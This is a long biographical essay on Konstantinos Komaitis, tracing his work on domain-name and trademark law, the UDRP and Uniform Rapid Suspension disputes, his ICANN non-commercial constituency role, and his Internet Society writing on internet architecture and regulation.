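# Konstantinos Komaitis: a career from domain-name law to AI governance

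## Law lecturer at Strathclyde and the book on domain names, to 2010

Konstantinos Komaitis is a Greek-trained lawyer who has argued for about twenty years about who should make the internet's rules. He is now a resident senior fellow at the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where he writes about internet and AI governance. He began as a law lecturer in Glasgow, working on the narrower question of who has the better claim to an internet address, the person who registered it or the company whose trademark it resembles.

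### Domain names, trademarks and ICANN

A domain name is a readable internet address, such as example.org, that stands in for the numerical address computers use. A person or organization (the registrant) pays a registrar, a company that sells registrations, to register the name for a renewable term. A registry keeps the master list of names for each top-level domain, such as .org or .com.

Only one registrant in the world can hold example.org at a time. A trademark is a word or sign that shows buyers which firm a product comes from, and the law usually protects it in only one country and for one kind of goods. Delta the airline and Delta the tap brand can therefore share a name without trouble, but there is only one delta.com. Such clashes are hard to avoid because almost every dictionary word in every major language is a trademark for something, as the lawyer Philip Corwin notes in *UDRP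 Review Is a Test of the MSM* (2026). They also invite cybersquatting, which means registering a name that matches somebody's trademark in order to sell it to them or profit from their customers.

Dealing with this fell to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit body that has coordinated the domain-name system since 1998. ICANN works through contracts, since it has no police or courts. It accredits registrars, which must write ICANN's policies into their agreements with customers. It develops those policies through multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and academics make rules together with governments, though at ICANN the governments only advise. The usual alternative is multilateral governance, where states negotiate among themselves, as in a United Nations body. In 2010 Komaitis complained that one of the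 participating groups, the trademark owners, had manipulated ICANN's process to serve its own interests.

### Education and the Strathclyde post

The best early record of Komaitis's training is *introducing myself* (Komaitis, 2009), an email he sent in September 2009 while standing for office in ICANN's constituency for non-commercial users. He listed a law degree from the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, a master's in international, European and commercial law from Sheffield, another in information technology and telecommunications law from Strathclyde, and a doctorate on domain names and trademarks, completed in 2007. He did not name the university that awarded the doctorate, though his publisher's author note groups it with the Strathclyde master's.

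In the text of that email he called himself "a law professor", but his signature read "Law Lecturer". In British universities, lecturer is near the bottom of the permanent grades, with senior lecturer above it and professor at the top. He signed as "Lecturer in Law" again in June 2010, when he announced his book in *New book on domain name regulation* (Komaitis, 2010), and he was still signing as a lecturer that October. By November 2011 he was signing as "Senior Lecturer".

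Later biographies do not distinguish his time as a lecturer from his time as a senior lecturer. WAN-IFRA's *Konstantinos Komaitis*, a speaker's note from the news publishers' association, describes his work before the Internet Society as that of a senior lecturer, which is true of his last rank. Others say he was a senior lecturer for seven years, which cannot be right, because he held that rank for at most two years before moving to the Internet Society in 2012. Seven years could be his whole time at Strathclyde if he started around 2005, before finishing his doctorate, but none of these documents gives a starting date.

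### Two ways to lose a domain name

In the late 1990s the member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for trademarks, patents and copyright, asked for a uniform way to handle cybersquatting across borders. WIPO published its report in April 1999, and ICANN built on it to adopt the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) that August.

Nobody signs up to the UDRP separately. Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999) the policy forms part of the registration contract, so whoever registers a .com name agrees in advance to answer complaints. A trademark owner who wants the name picks a dispute-resolution provider from ICANN's approved list (WIPO itself is the leading one), files a complaint and pays the fee. The complainant must then prove all of the following:

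1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

A panel of one or three people decides. If the registrant is the one who asks for three, the two sides split the fees.

The policy gives four examples of bad faith and three of legitimate interest, but neither list is exhaustive. The examples of bad faith are buying the name mainly to sell it at a profit to the trademark's owner or a competitor, repeatedly blocking trademark owners from names that match their marks, disrupting a competitor's business, and luring visitors for commercial gain by confusing them about who runs the site. A registrant can show a legitimate interest by, for example, having prepared a genuine business under the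 name before the dispute, being commonly known by the name, or making a "legitimate noncommercial or fair use" of it.

A panel can order only the cancellation of the name or its transfer to the complainant. The registrar waits ten business days and then carries out the order, unless the registrant has filed a lawsuit in the meantime. Either side can go to court before or after the procedure.

In the same year, the United States gave trademark owners a second route, the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act (ACPA), which lets them sue in court. According to the Ninth Circuit's *15.33 Anti-Cybersquatting (15 U.S.C. § 1125(d))*, a federal appeals court's guidance on the statute, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant registered, trafficked in or used a domain name identical or confusingly similar to a protected mark, with a bad-faith intent to profit from the mark. A defendant who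 loses can owe damages as well as lose the name. The owner can ask for statutory damages instead of proving actual loss, and the US Code, as published by govinfo, sets these at $1,000 to $100,000 per domain name. The act also allows suits *in rem*, against the domain name itself instead of the person who holds it.

An invented case shows how the two differ. A kettle maker owns the trademark Tarnwick, and one of its kettles scalds a customer. The customer registers tarnwick.org and posts other buyers' safety complaints there. The site has no advertising and sells nothing.

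Under the UDRP, the company wins the first point because her domain name is identical to its mark. She should win the second because her use is noncommercial, but panels have long disagreed about critics who use the trademark alone as their domain name. WIPO-ICA (2025), the final report of a review by WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group of domain-name investors, describes two historical camps among panels and a majority that now supports transfer when a critic's domain name is identical to the mark. She would have a stronger case with tarnwickscalds.org. On the third point, her conduct matches none of the four examples of bad faith, but a panel that sees impersonation can find another kind of bad faith. If she loses, she has ten business days to find a lawyer and sue.

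In an American court the company has the harder task, since she makes no money from the site and is not trying to. Offering to hand over the name for compensation would weaken her position, because under Ninth Circuit law, using a mark for leverage in a business dispute is enough to show bad-faith intent to profit. Even a good defence costs money, and she would risk an award of $100,000 against her, so many people in her place would give up the name.

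### The argument of the book

In *The Current State of Domain Name Regulation*, Komaitis (2010) divides the problems with this system into intellectual, institutional and ethical ones. He summarises his conclusion in the subtitle, *Domain Names as Second Class Citizens in a Mark-Dominated World*. The book grew out of his doctoral thesis.

Nobody had settled what a domain name is. It might be a sort of trademark, a right under a service contract, or property, and American courts had split on the point. Komaitis treats it as property, but *sui generis* (of its own kind), with rules independent of trademark law. He relies on the "bundle of rights" view, in which ownership is a collection of separate entitlements (to use a thing, to keep others off it, to sell it) that can attach to intangible things as well as to land. In his overview, CircleID's *New Book on Domain Name Regulation*, he also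 cites the philosopher Morris Cohen's 1927 warning against blurring *dominium*, ownership of things, with *imperium*, sovereign power. His clearest example is trademarks. Trademark rights are limited by territory, by the freedom to use generic words and by free speech, and he argues that online they have exceeded those limits.

Whether the law treats a domain name as property or only as a contractual right matters to registrants, partly because of the last clause of the 1999 policy. It lets the registrar change the dispute policy at any time with ICANN's permission, and a customer who objects can only cancel the registration, without a refund. A registrant who owns the name can at least question the right to change the terms of ownership, but one whose whole interest comes from the contract has little to complain about.

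Still, calling domain names property supports Komaitis's case less than he needs. He accepts that trademarks are property too, so the label sets one owner against another without establishing which should win. It is also in tension with his attack on the ACPA, because a court can hear a suit against a domain name only if the name is a thing that can have a location, and that is easier to argue if the name is property.

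His institutional criticism is stronger, and much of it can be checked against the UDRP's text. He compares the procedure with arbitration, which is similar but normally requires both parties to agree to the tribunal. Under the UDRP, the registrant consents through a standard contract before any dispute exists and has no say over the provider. The complainant decides whether to use the procedure and chooses the provider. Since complainants bring the business, a provider has some reason to please them, though this does not prove that any panel decided a case wrongly.

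He also thinks the UDRP outgrew its purpose. It was supposed to cover a small fraction of trademark infringements, but in his account it became an international body of "soft law", with panels remaking trademark doctrine as they decide cases. Komaitis (2011) names three distortions in *Trade mark law's increment through the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy*, an article published the year after the book. Panels protect the word itself instead of the consumer whom the mark is meant to inform, use a simplified test for confusion, and disregard fair use, including critical speech. The Tarnwick customer faces all three. No buyer who reads her page could think the kettle maker wrote it, but she may still lose the address because of the word in it.

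His main objection to the ACPA is that it extends American trademark rights beyond the national border, where they would normally stop. A suit against the domain name itself can bring a registrant on another continent under American law because the .com registry is in the United States.

The ethical problem, which Komaitis discusses in a chapter whose title refers to "haves" and "have-nots", follows from the other two. He wants a "domain name polis", named after the Greek city-state, in which fairness, equality and lawfulness would guide any change to the policy. He proposes legal recognition of domain names as an independent right, a fairer procedure, and a dispute policy that keeps within the traditional limits of trademark law. He also wants ICANN to reject the proposals of its Implementation Recommendation Team, which he was fighting inside ICANN at the time. The team was dominated by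 trademark interests and had drawn up protections for the coming new top-level domains. In the overview he presents the reforms only as principles, without specifying who should appoint panels or hear appeals.

### Reviews, and the case for the UDRP

The political scientist Milton Mueller, reviewing the book in the Internet Governance Project's *Domain names as second class citizens* (2010), called it the first decent book-length treatment of the conflict and found the case for registrants' property rights convincing. But he found the prose heavy in places and said Komaitis had misunderstood part of the technology. Komaitis wrote that ICANN enforces decisions by altering the registrant's details in the root, the system's top-level directory, when the change happens at the registry for the particular top-level domain. Mueller thought this mistake did not affect the legal argument, which seems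 right. A reader replied under the review that scholars in Latin America had been debating the legal nature of domain names for over a decade, in languages other than English.

The academic review is kinder but less useful. Anan Shawqi Younes (2010), reviewing *The Current State of Domain Name Regulation* for the journal SCRIPTed, goes through the book part by part, calls its content excellent and suggests that the publisher reconsider the £80 price. Younes never compares the book's argument with that of a defender of the UDRP. The endorsements on the publisher's page come from people in Komaitis's own circles: the chair of ICANN's non-commercial constituency, a Strathclyde academic, and Kathryn Kleiman, who had been fighting the trademark proposals alongside him.

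Ken Ryan, a reader of Komaitis's overview, raised a sharper objection. He counted more than a hundred US trademarks containing his surname, nine of them consisting of that word alone, and pointed out that only one owner could ever have ryan.com. He suggested that perhaps the title had things backwards and trademarks were the second-class citizens. The objection is partly right, because scarcity hurts mark owners too. But the UDRP was meant to take names from dishonest claimants, not to share them out among honest ones, and Komaitis objects to how it distinguishes between the two.

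WIPO and its allies would answer that it tells them apart rather well. According to WIPO-ICA, brand owners had recovered over 100,000 domain names through almost 80,000 cases at WIPO alone. Some 7,000 cases were dismissed in the registrant's favour, and in about 500 of those the complainant was rebuked for abusing the process. The alternative is litigation in several countries at once, which few can afford. Corwin, the Internet Commerce Association's first counsel, adds that registrants also benefit from a fairly predictable forum in which to contest false accusations, and that consumers are safer because cybersquatted names are often used for phishing and selling counterfeit goods.

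These are serious benefits, and for plain fraud the UDRP is hard to improve on. But the figures do not show whether panels are biased. Panels dismiss fewer than one case in ten, which could mean that they lean towards trademark owners, but could equally mean that most complaints concern obvious squatters who never reply, as the WIPO-ICA project team argues. Testing these explanations would take a study of contested cases only, preferably one that also examined how courts decided similar cases. In 2025, a group of academics and civil liberties lawyers objected in their *Comments to the Initial Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* that the draft lacked data, reflected the worldview of trademark owners and bypassed clear free speech concerns.

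The defenders have moved some way towards Komaitis on procedure. The project team, which included panelists, brand owners' lawyers and a domain investor, unanimously backed an internal appeal, partly because a registrant who loses has no grounds to sue in some countries' courts. The team could not agree on whether the policy's wording on free speech needed to change, and suggested further work. Komaitis was among the outside experts it consulted, listed under non-commercial users and academics. The team made no concession to his larger thesis. It saw no need for a wholesale revision of the trademark-based framework, and property rights in domain names were not among its topics.

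### The UDRP since the book

ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026), a draft released for comment in June 2026, keeps the three things a complainant must prove, the examples of bad faith, the defences and the two remedies as they have stood since 1999. An update that took effect in August 2025 brought the text into line with newer rules on registration data. The draft would add a special track for complaints by intergovernmental organizations, in which a registrant who loses could take the case to binding arbitration and have it heard afresh. ICANN published a summary of the comments in September 2026, but the final text is still to come.

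A full review of the UDRP has been pending for most of the time since the book appeared. ICANN committed to one in 2011. In 2016 the council that manages policy for generic domains such as .com began a two-phase project and left the UDRP for the second phase. The first phase, on protections for new top-level domains, took more than four years. The council then postponed the second phase for 18 months in 2023 and, most recently, for another six months in May 2025, according to the GAC's *Review of the Uniform Dispute Resolution Procedure (UDRP)*, a February 2026 briefing for ICANN's committee of governments.

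As ICANN's June 2026 meeting in Seville approached, Corwin found no start date and no work on a revised charter. He attributes the delay to fatigue after the first phase, competing priorities, and fear that any revision might weaken the policy for trademark owners. At a meeting of registries and registrars in Manchester that April, the organiser of a session on the review had planned a panel discussion, but he spoke alone because none of their representatives would join it.

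## Speaking for non-commercial users at ICANN, 2005 to 2012

Komaitis made the same case inside ICANN. According to ICANNWiki, an online encyclopedia about ICANN, he joined the organization's Non-Commercial Users Constituency (NCUC) in 2005, two years before he finished his doctorate. In 2009 he helped negotiate the trademark rules for new top-level domains, and he chaired the constituency from December 2010 until he resigned in May 2012.

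### How ICANN makes policy on generic domains

The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops ICANN's policy on generic top-level domains such as .com and .org. Its members belong to four stakeholder groups, including one for registries and one for registrars. The commercial group contains separate constituencies for businesses, internet service providers and intellectual property lawyers. The Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG) is for people and organizations that use domain names for purposes other than trade. The groups send representatives to a council, which sets up teams to work out policies and then votes on them. The ICANN board makes the final decision. A committee of governments and At-Large, a separate body for individual internet users, give advice.

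The NCUC is part of the NCSG. GNSO's *Non-Commercial Users*, ICANN's 2012 page on the constituency, lists its constituents as non-profit organizations in fields such as education, religion and human rights, and families and individuals who register names for personal use. By then the NCSG also included a second constituency, the NPOC, which represents non-profits' operational concerns. Komaitis filed *Comments on the Non-Commercial SG Charter* about the document that set out how the NCSG would work, and later held one of the NCUC's seats on the NCSG's policy committee.

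The NCUC's main opponents on trademark questions are the Intellectual Property Constituency and the Business Constituency. Registries and registrars can be allies because they would have to carry out any extra checks and perhaps pay for them.

### What trademark owners asked for

ICANN was preparing to allow hundreds of new top-level domains. A company like the kettle maker Tarnwick, used to watching .com and a few others, would have to think about names such as tarnwick.shop and tarnwick.reviews. The board set up the Implementation Recommendation Team in March 2009 to look for solutions (ICANN, 2012).

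This was the trademark-dominated team that Komaitis attacked in his book. It proposed a clearinghouse, a central database of trademarks for new registries to consult, and a Globally Protected Marks List, which would keep others from registering the listed names in any new domain. It also proposed Uniform Rapid Suspension (URS), a faster and cheaper procedure than the UDRP for taking down domain names in the most blatant cases of cybersquatting.

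Komaitis spoke for the NCUC at a consultation on the plan in London. In August 2009 he and Kathryn Kleiman, a trademark lawyer who had helped to draft the UDRP, sent ICANN three papers on the plan. In *The IRT Proposals of a Globally Protected Marks List*, Komaitis and Kleiman (2009) objected that the list would protect strings of letters however people used them, which goes beyond even the law on famous marks. Their complaint about the URS was largely about time, since a trademark owner could spend months preparing a case and then file it in mid-August, when the registrant was on holiday and the notice was sitting in a spam filter.

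They offered two alternatives. The lawyer Paul Keating wanted to drop the URS and amend the UDRP so that a registrant who failed to respond would lose the web page but could come back later and have it restored. The registrar eNom wanted to keep the URS only for serial cybersquatters, meaning those with at least 26 names aimed at one trademark, or 72 aimed at several marks of the same owner. On its own, eNom's version would miss someone running a single convincing phishing site. Komaitis and Kleiman replied that phishing was a crime, for which registrars already had takedown procedures.

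That October, ICANN's staff published their own version. They dropped the protected marks list, a change Komaitis and Kleiman welcomed. But they gave registrants only 14 days to answer a URS complaint, compared with 20 under the UDRP, and treated a faulty answer as no answer.

### The Special Trademark Issues team

On 12 October 2009 the board asked the GNSO whether it approved of the staff's model or could propose something at least as effective. The council responded on 28 October by creating the Special Trademark Issues team. The commercial and non-commercial groups had four seats each, registries and registrars two each, and At-Large and the council's independent appointees one each, with a government observer. The non-commercial members were Komaitis, Kleiman, Robin Gross and Wendy Seltzer. The team held several conference calls a week for six weeks and finished on 11 December.

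Komaitis (2010) wrote in *My Personal Statement to ICANN on its trademark policies* that there were "no winners and no losers". *Special Trademark Issues Review Team Recommendations* (Milam, 2009), which gives the level of agreement on each point, suggests that his side did rather well on the details. The team limited the clearinghouse to registered trademarks, plus unregistered ones that a court had upheld, and to exact matches, so Yahoo could enter its own name but not "yahoosports". An entry would create no legal right. Anyone trying to register a matching name would get a notice explaining that the law might protect their use as noncommercial or fair. Registries could also decline to protect marks from countries that register trademarks without a substantive examination. The Intellectual Property Constituency strongly opposed this, since most of Europe falls into that category.

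The non-commercial members lost the larger argument, as they had wanted neither mechanism and the team made both compulsory for new domains. The team chose a single database over the regional clearinghouses they had proposed, though regional experts would check the entries. The URS would cover registrants with only one offending name as well as serial squatters. Komaitis thought the real need was to amend the UDRP, which was outside the team's task.

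In a one-sentence minority statement, they and the registries said that trademark holders should bear the clearinghouse's costs. The Business Constituency's main complaint about the URS, in a six-page dissent, was that a winning trademark owner could not take over the name. An owner who wanted to keep the name out of circulation would have to bring a UDRP case anyway, and the saving would be only 10 to 20 percent once lawyers' time was included. At-Large, though it represents ordinary users, also favoured transfer, because it would leave fewer squatted names to confuse people.

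Komaitis and his three colleagues answered in February 2010 that examiners should not decide a case with one remedy in mind and then impose another. A trademark owner who wanted the name itself could use the UDRP. They had the better argument on this point, because a quick procedure will make mistakes, and it is much easier to restore a suspended name than to recover one that a competitor now owns. But they never really answered the complaint about cost, beyond Komaitis telling trademark owners with large legal bills to find a cheaper law firm.

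### How the URS works

Under the team's design, a case would run like this:

1. **Complaint.** The trademark owner files a short complaint on a standard form, alleging the same three things as under the UDRP. The trademark must come from a country that examines applications before registering them.
2. **Lock.** If the complaint passes an initial check, the registrant can no longer transfer the name, but the website and email keep working.
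3. **Notice.** The provider notifies the registrant by email, fax and certified post, in the language of the registration.
4. **Response.** The registrant has 20 days to answer, free of charge.
5. **Examination.** One examiner with legal training considers the merits, even if the registrant never answers, and aims to decide within three business days.
6. **Proof.** The owner must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence. If there is any genuine issue to contest, the examiner rejects the complaint.
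7. **Suspension.** If the owner wins, an information page replaces the website for the rest of the registration term. The owner can pay to extend this by a year.

The standard of proof is the greatest improvement on the UDRP, whose panels generally ask only which side is more likely to be right. Suppose the Tarnwick customer had posted her safety complaints at tarnwick.reviews. The team's rules borrow "safe harbors" from the policy of Nominet, the .uk registry, and one covers sites operated solely to criticise a business. UDRP panels have disagreed about critics like her for years, so an examiner could hardly find that there was no contestable issue. She would probably keep the name, though she might lose it if the company then filed a UDRP complaint.

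She would also have an internal appeal, which the UDRP lacks. If she missed the notice and lost by default, she could respond at any time while the domain was still registered and get her site back while an examiner reviewed the case afresh. A company that filed two abusive complaints would be barred from the URS for a year.

In other ways she would be worse off. Under the UDRP she could ask for three panelists, but in the URS a single examiner always makes the first decision. If she lost, her site would promptly be taken offline, whereas the UDRP would give her ten business days to find a lawyer and sue. The site would stay offline during an appeal. A company that loses in the URS can file again under the UDRP, so she might have to win twice to keep her domain name.

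Not all of the team's recommendations survived. In April 2010 Komaitis complained that ICANN's staff had renamed the safe harbors "defenses", once again treated answers that broke the filing rules as defaults, and dropped a compulsory review of the URS after one year, which the team had unanimously supported. Trademark owners were also dissatisfied. The Intellectual Property Constituency did not consider trademark protection "adequately addressed", while the International Trademark Association, in comments collected in ICANN's *Summary analysis special trademarks issues report* (2010), called the recommendations an improvement but wanted more protection. The final procedure, ICANN's *Uniform Rapid Suspension System ("URS")* (2013), restored the 14-day deadline for the answer. CircleID's *ICANN's Uniform Rapid Suspension* (2014) reported a 500-word limit on complaints and a filing fee of $375.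 The Business Constituency had put the UDRP fee at one large provider at $1,300.

Komaitis's publisher calls him "a drafter" of the URS, and he was signing letters as "URS Drafter" by December 2009. The description is fair if it means he was one of the 14 full members of a team that rewrote the procedure. But the trademark owners' team had invented the procedure, and ICANN's staff revised it before and after his team's work. The report names Margie Milam as author and does not record who proposed which clause.

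### The quarrel over fast-track UDRP cases

While the team was still at work, WIPO announced a fast track of its own for UDRP cases. Komaitis listed ten objections on his blog. He wrote that WIPO was making policy when its job was to provide a service, that it had not consulted all the interested parties, and that it would treat the 75% of registrants who do not defend themselves as acting in bad faith. He wanted ICANN to order WIPO to stop and to revoke its accreditation if it refused.

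Erik Wilbers of WIPO said that the organization was changing only its own case practice, not the policy or its rules. He attributed the change to the growth in registrations, many of them automated. Komaitis was right that speed can affect a registrant's rights even if the rules stay the same, and a provider offering quicker decisions would attract complainants from its competitors. But he called for the removal of the leading UDRP provider while complaining, in the same post, that it had not yet disclosed which cases the fast track would cover.

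In December he and other non-commercial members made the argument more carefully against a similar plan from the Czech Arbitration Court, a much newer provider. They wrote that the board had just sent the URS back to the GNSO because fast decisions affect substantive rights, and that it should treat this plan the same way.

### Chair of the NCUC

Gross, the outgoing chair, nominated Komaitis in October 2010, citing his work on the trademark team and on MAPO, a group that dealt with objections to new domains on grounds of morality and public order. He accepted in *Accepting the nomination of NCUC chair* (Komaitis, 2010) and stood unopposed. *Election Results* (Doria, 2010) reports that he received 85 votes, with none for "none of the above". ICANNWiki gives his term as January 2011 to January 2012, but Gross told members that the term would begin at the end of ICANN's December meeting in Cartagena.

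In *Nomination for NCUC Chair*, Komaitis (2011) accepted a second nomination that November and counted the rejection of the trademark owners' 2009 report among the constituency's successes. Kleiman had written in an article for CircleID that the board passed the report to the whole GNSO without rejecting it, and that the Special Trademark Issues team accepted most of its recommendations. Her version is closer to what happened, since only one of the three proposals she and Komaitis had fought in August 2009, the protected marks list, disappeared.

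In the same email he answered members' complaints that the constituency's leaders were not being transparent, including about who received travel money and who represented the NCUC on committees. He admitted mistakes but denied that they had harmed democracy. He said the executive committee had taken part in all the major decisions, "even at a late stage", and would have no purpose if the whole membership had to debate everything. This only partly answers the complaints, because a committee can make decisions itself and still tell members how it reached them. The remark about a late stage also suggests that the chair had sometimes acted before consulting the committee.

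By 20 December he was setting out the new executive committee's work. The first task was to revise the NCUC charter to match the NCSG's, and the whole membership would vote on the new version. In *new EC and tasks for new year* (Komaitis, 2011), he also asked that Milton Mueller remain treasurer, a role Mueller had held "for a long time now". Mueller had favourably reviewed Komaitis's book the year before, so that review came from a colleague.

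The second term was short. On 11 April 2012, he told members in *Stepping down as Chair of NCUC* (Komaitis, 2012) that the Internet Society had offered him a job as a policy adviser the day before, and that he was leaving because of a possible conflict of interest. He formally resigned on 2 May. David Cake, the committee's representative for Asia and the Pacific, became interim chair until elections, which were due before ICANN's October meeting.

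### Use of the URS today

In 2009 the Business Constituency wondered whether anybody would use the URS. Trademark owners do use it, but recent counts are hard to find, and the annual figures cover the UDRP. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) reports 6,282 cases at WIPO under the UDRP and similar country-code policies, up slightly from 6,168 in 2024. The older UDRP is clearly still in demand, but its caseload is weak evidence of how well the URS works, because ICANN designed the URS for new top-level domains and not for .com. ICANN was still revising the text in October 2025, when its staff circulated a draft of *Uniform Rapid Suspension System ("URS")* (2025) with changes for intergovernmental organizations.

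## The Internet Society and writing on internet infrastructure, 2012 to 2022

Komaitis gave up the NCUC chair to join the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet. The society is the organizational home of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers write many of the internet's technical standards. It had more than 80,000 members and 116 chapters by 2016, according to *Testimony of Sally Wentworth before U.S. House about IANA Transition* (Wentworth, 2016). During his nine years there, his work widened from trademarks to the design of the network.

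### From policy adviser to senior director

Komaitis joined the Internet Society in July 2012 as a policy adviser, according to his CircleID profile. His WAN-IFRA speaker's note lists him as a senior policy adviser who led work on the digital economy, including competition and intellectual property, and as an arbitrator for the Czech Arbitration Court, a UDRP provider. By 2019 he was a senior director, according to his speaker's note for NetHui, a New Zealand internet conference.

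Komaitis worked at the Internet Society for about nine years, starting as an adviser. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank he later joined, wrongly says he was a senior director there for ten. The best evidence for when he left comes from Techdirt, an American technology blog that has published him since August 2020. He signed as senior director on 20 May 2021, and by 4 October he was a policy fellow at the Brave New Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the anti-censorship tool Lantern. The European Internet Forum also lists the fellowship, but without dates. His later Techdirt articles include *When The Internet Grew Up* (Komaitis, 2025), on age limits for social media.

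### The IANA transition

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions consist of keeping the master lists of internet addresses, top-level domains and the codes that technical protocols use, so that no two parties end up with the same one. ICANN has done this work since 2000, at first under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department.

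The US government had described its oversight as temporary since 1998. In March 2014 the NTIA offered to give it up if the internet community could agree on a plan. The plan had to support multistakeholder governance, keep the domain-name system stable, satisfy the users of IANA's services and preserve the internet's openness. The NTIA would not accept another government or an intergovernmental body in its place. The communities responsible for names, numbers and protocols each wrote a proposal, a coordination group combined them, and another group drafted reforms to make ICANN more accountable. The handover took place in 2016.

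Milton Mueller, the NCUC's former treasurer, has written a history of the transition. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, he traces the decision to a UN telecommunications conference in late 2012, where other governments attacked the United States for promoting non-governmental rule while keeping special powers for itself. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance then added pressure. Mueller says ICANN had avoided real accountability for years, so the US government made reform a condition of the transition.

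Komaitis gave a gentler account before the handover, when Sana Ali interviewed him for a London School of Economics blog. He said nobody would ever know exactly what had prompted the decision, and he preferred to credit the internet community's growing maturity. When asked what would keep ICANN's board accountable without American oversight, he said the board could not risk damaging the legitimacy of the multistakeholder model. If Mueller is right, that is a weak safeguard, because ICANN had always faced that risk. His employer, the Internet Society (2015), was more demanding in its formal comments. It warned that the new structure's complexity could make decisions less transparent, and asked whether the reforms did enough to prevent capture by one group.

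According to the Lisbon Council's biography, Komaitis "led a series of high-level projects", including the IANA stewardship transition. The Atlantic Council also lists it among the initiatives he led at the society. The society's documents show him explaining and promoting the process. In *The IANA Stewardship Transition* (Komaitis, 2015), he urged readers to comment on the draft plan and noted that the views were his own. Wentworth, the society's vice president for global policy, presented its paper on the transition principles and testified to Congress. The society's formal comments do not mention Komaitis. He may well have led staff work that was not publicly documented. But the society was only one participant, with two seats on the coordination group, so nobody there led the transition as a whole.

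### The internet way of networking

In 2019 the society began work on a definition of what makes the internet different from other computer networks. The result was the Internet Society's *The Internet Way of Networking* (2020), which sets out five "critical properties":

1. Anyone can join by making an arrangement with a nearby network, and all networks share the Internet Protocol.
2. The technology consists of open, reusable building blocks, so an inventor can add a service without rebuilding everything beneath it.
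3. Almost 70,000 networks each decide how to route their own traffic.
4. Addresses and domain names mean the same thing everywhere.
5. The network has no special purpose and can carry uses that its designers never imagined.

The society admits that each choice has drawbacks. A network that grows through the market can leave out people who cannot pay. Without a central authority over routing, mistakes and deliberate attacks can interrupt connections or expose traffic to spying. A general-purpose network does no single job especially well, so streaming companies had to build elaborate systems of local copies.

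Komaitis turned this description into a test for legislation in *The Silver Lining Of Internet Regulation* (Komaitis, 2020), published in August, a month before the society's paper. Governments have long used regulatory impact assessments to judge whether a proposed rule would solve the problem, whether its benefits justify its costs and who would bear those costs. He wanted governments to also ask whether a proposed internet law would affect the internet itself. He argued that much bad regulation tries to fix a social problem by interfering with the underlying technology, which he called a "category error".

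One of his examples is data localization, a requirement to keep data within a country's borders. Suppose a government orders Tarnwick, the kettle maker, to store its customers' records locally. An ordinary assessment would cover whether this protects the customers and what it costs. Tarnwick could afford to rent servers in another country, but a small online shop might stop selling there. To answer Komaitis's extra question, an assessor would check the rule against each property. Higher costs of entry would weaken the first, and a ban on sending the records abroad would interfere with the third, because networks could no longer choose the most efficient route. A milder rule that required only a local copy would not affect routing. The question is probably most useful for helping legislators choose between versions of a law.

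It is less helpful with his other example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Komaitis thought the law had largely achieved its aim of setting privacy standards. But within about two months after it took effect, more than 1,000 websites had become unavailable to European users. The answer to his question is yes, the GDPR did affect the internet, but he did not conclude that Europe should have done without it. He offered no way to weigh the lost websites against better privacy, or to decide how much to blame the law when site owners chose to block Europeans instead of complying.

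The society launched its Internet Impact Assessment Toolkit that September. The Internet Society's *About the Internet Way of Networking* compares such assessments to environmental impact assessments and says the society wanted its community to add them to its "advocacy work". Campaigners can fairly use them for advocacy, but a government would still need an assessor with no position on the bill being assessed.

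### Upload filters and technical standards

Upload filters are programs that check what users post against categories of forbidden material. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive made them a practical policy tool without naming them. In *Upload Filters And The Internet Architecture* (2020), Komaitis and Farzaneh Badiei, who directed a social media governance project at Yale Law School, argued against making upload filters compulsory.

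They first argued that automated filters make mistakes. YouTube's Content ID system had briefly removed NASA's own public-domain video of a Mars landing in 2012, and in 2016 YouTube's algorithms took down a Harvard law professor's lecture because it included snippets of songs. They also argued that a law meant to restrain the biggest companies would strengthen them, because Content ID reportedly cost $100 million to build and smaller platforms would have to license a filter from a larger competitor.

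They also made an architectural argument about the filters that large platforms shared through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry consortium open only to approved members. If governments required those filters, a private group would in effect set standards for everyone, and a service that protected its users' messages from inspection might become unlawful because a filter could not read them.

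This last point is the most persuasive, since a mandate would rule out some designs. The claim that filters damage the internet's architecture in general is less convincing, because a platform runs them on its own service and the underlying networks carry packets as before. Two embarrassing takedowns also do not show how often filters make mistakes, or whether human moderators would do better with the same volume of material.

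He next criticized government influence on technical standards. In April 2021 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, included standards in their joint declaration. Komaitis and Dominique Lazanski, a standards consultant, traced this to a proposal by Huawei, supported by China, to replace current internet technology with "New IP". Huawei had made the proposal at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. In *G7 And Technical Standards* (Komaitis and Lazanski, 2021) they distinguished China's wish for a new, government-led infrastructure from the West's wish to encourage standards it considered strategically important. They wrote that both would bring politics into standards-setting, which had mostly avoided it.

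They defended the IETF's method, in which anyone can take part, decisions are made by consensus, and standards are voluntary and succeed if people find them useful. Intergovernmental bodies, by contrast, bargain between national interests. They conceded that the open process has flaws but did not name any. Surprisingly, they said little about the influence of large companies, although Komaitis had warned six months earlier that a few companies could become a standards body for filters. New IP, the proposal that worried them, also failed to get past the ITU's study groups, so the intergovernmental process had at least stopped it.

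### Parler, KiwiFarms and the companies underneath

An infrastructure provider, a company that hosts, protects or carries other people's sites, can make a whole site unreachable, whereas Facebook can delete a single post and leave the rest of a person's account alone. Between January 2021 and October 2022, Komaitis wrote three articles about when infrastructure providers should cut off a site, and his position changed over that time.

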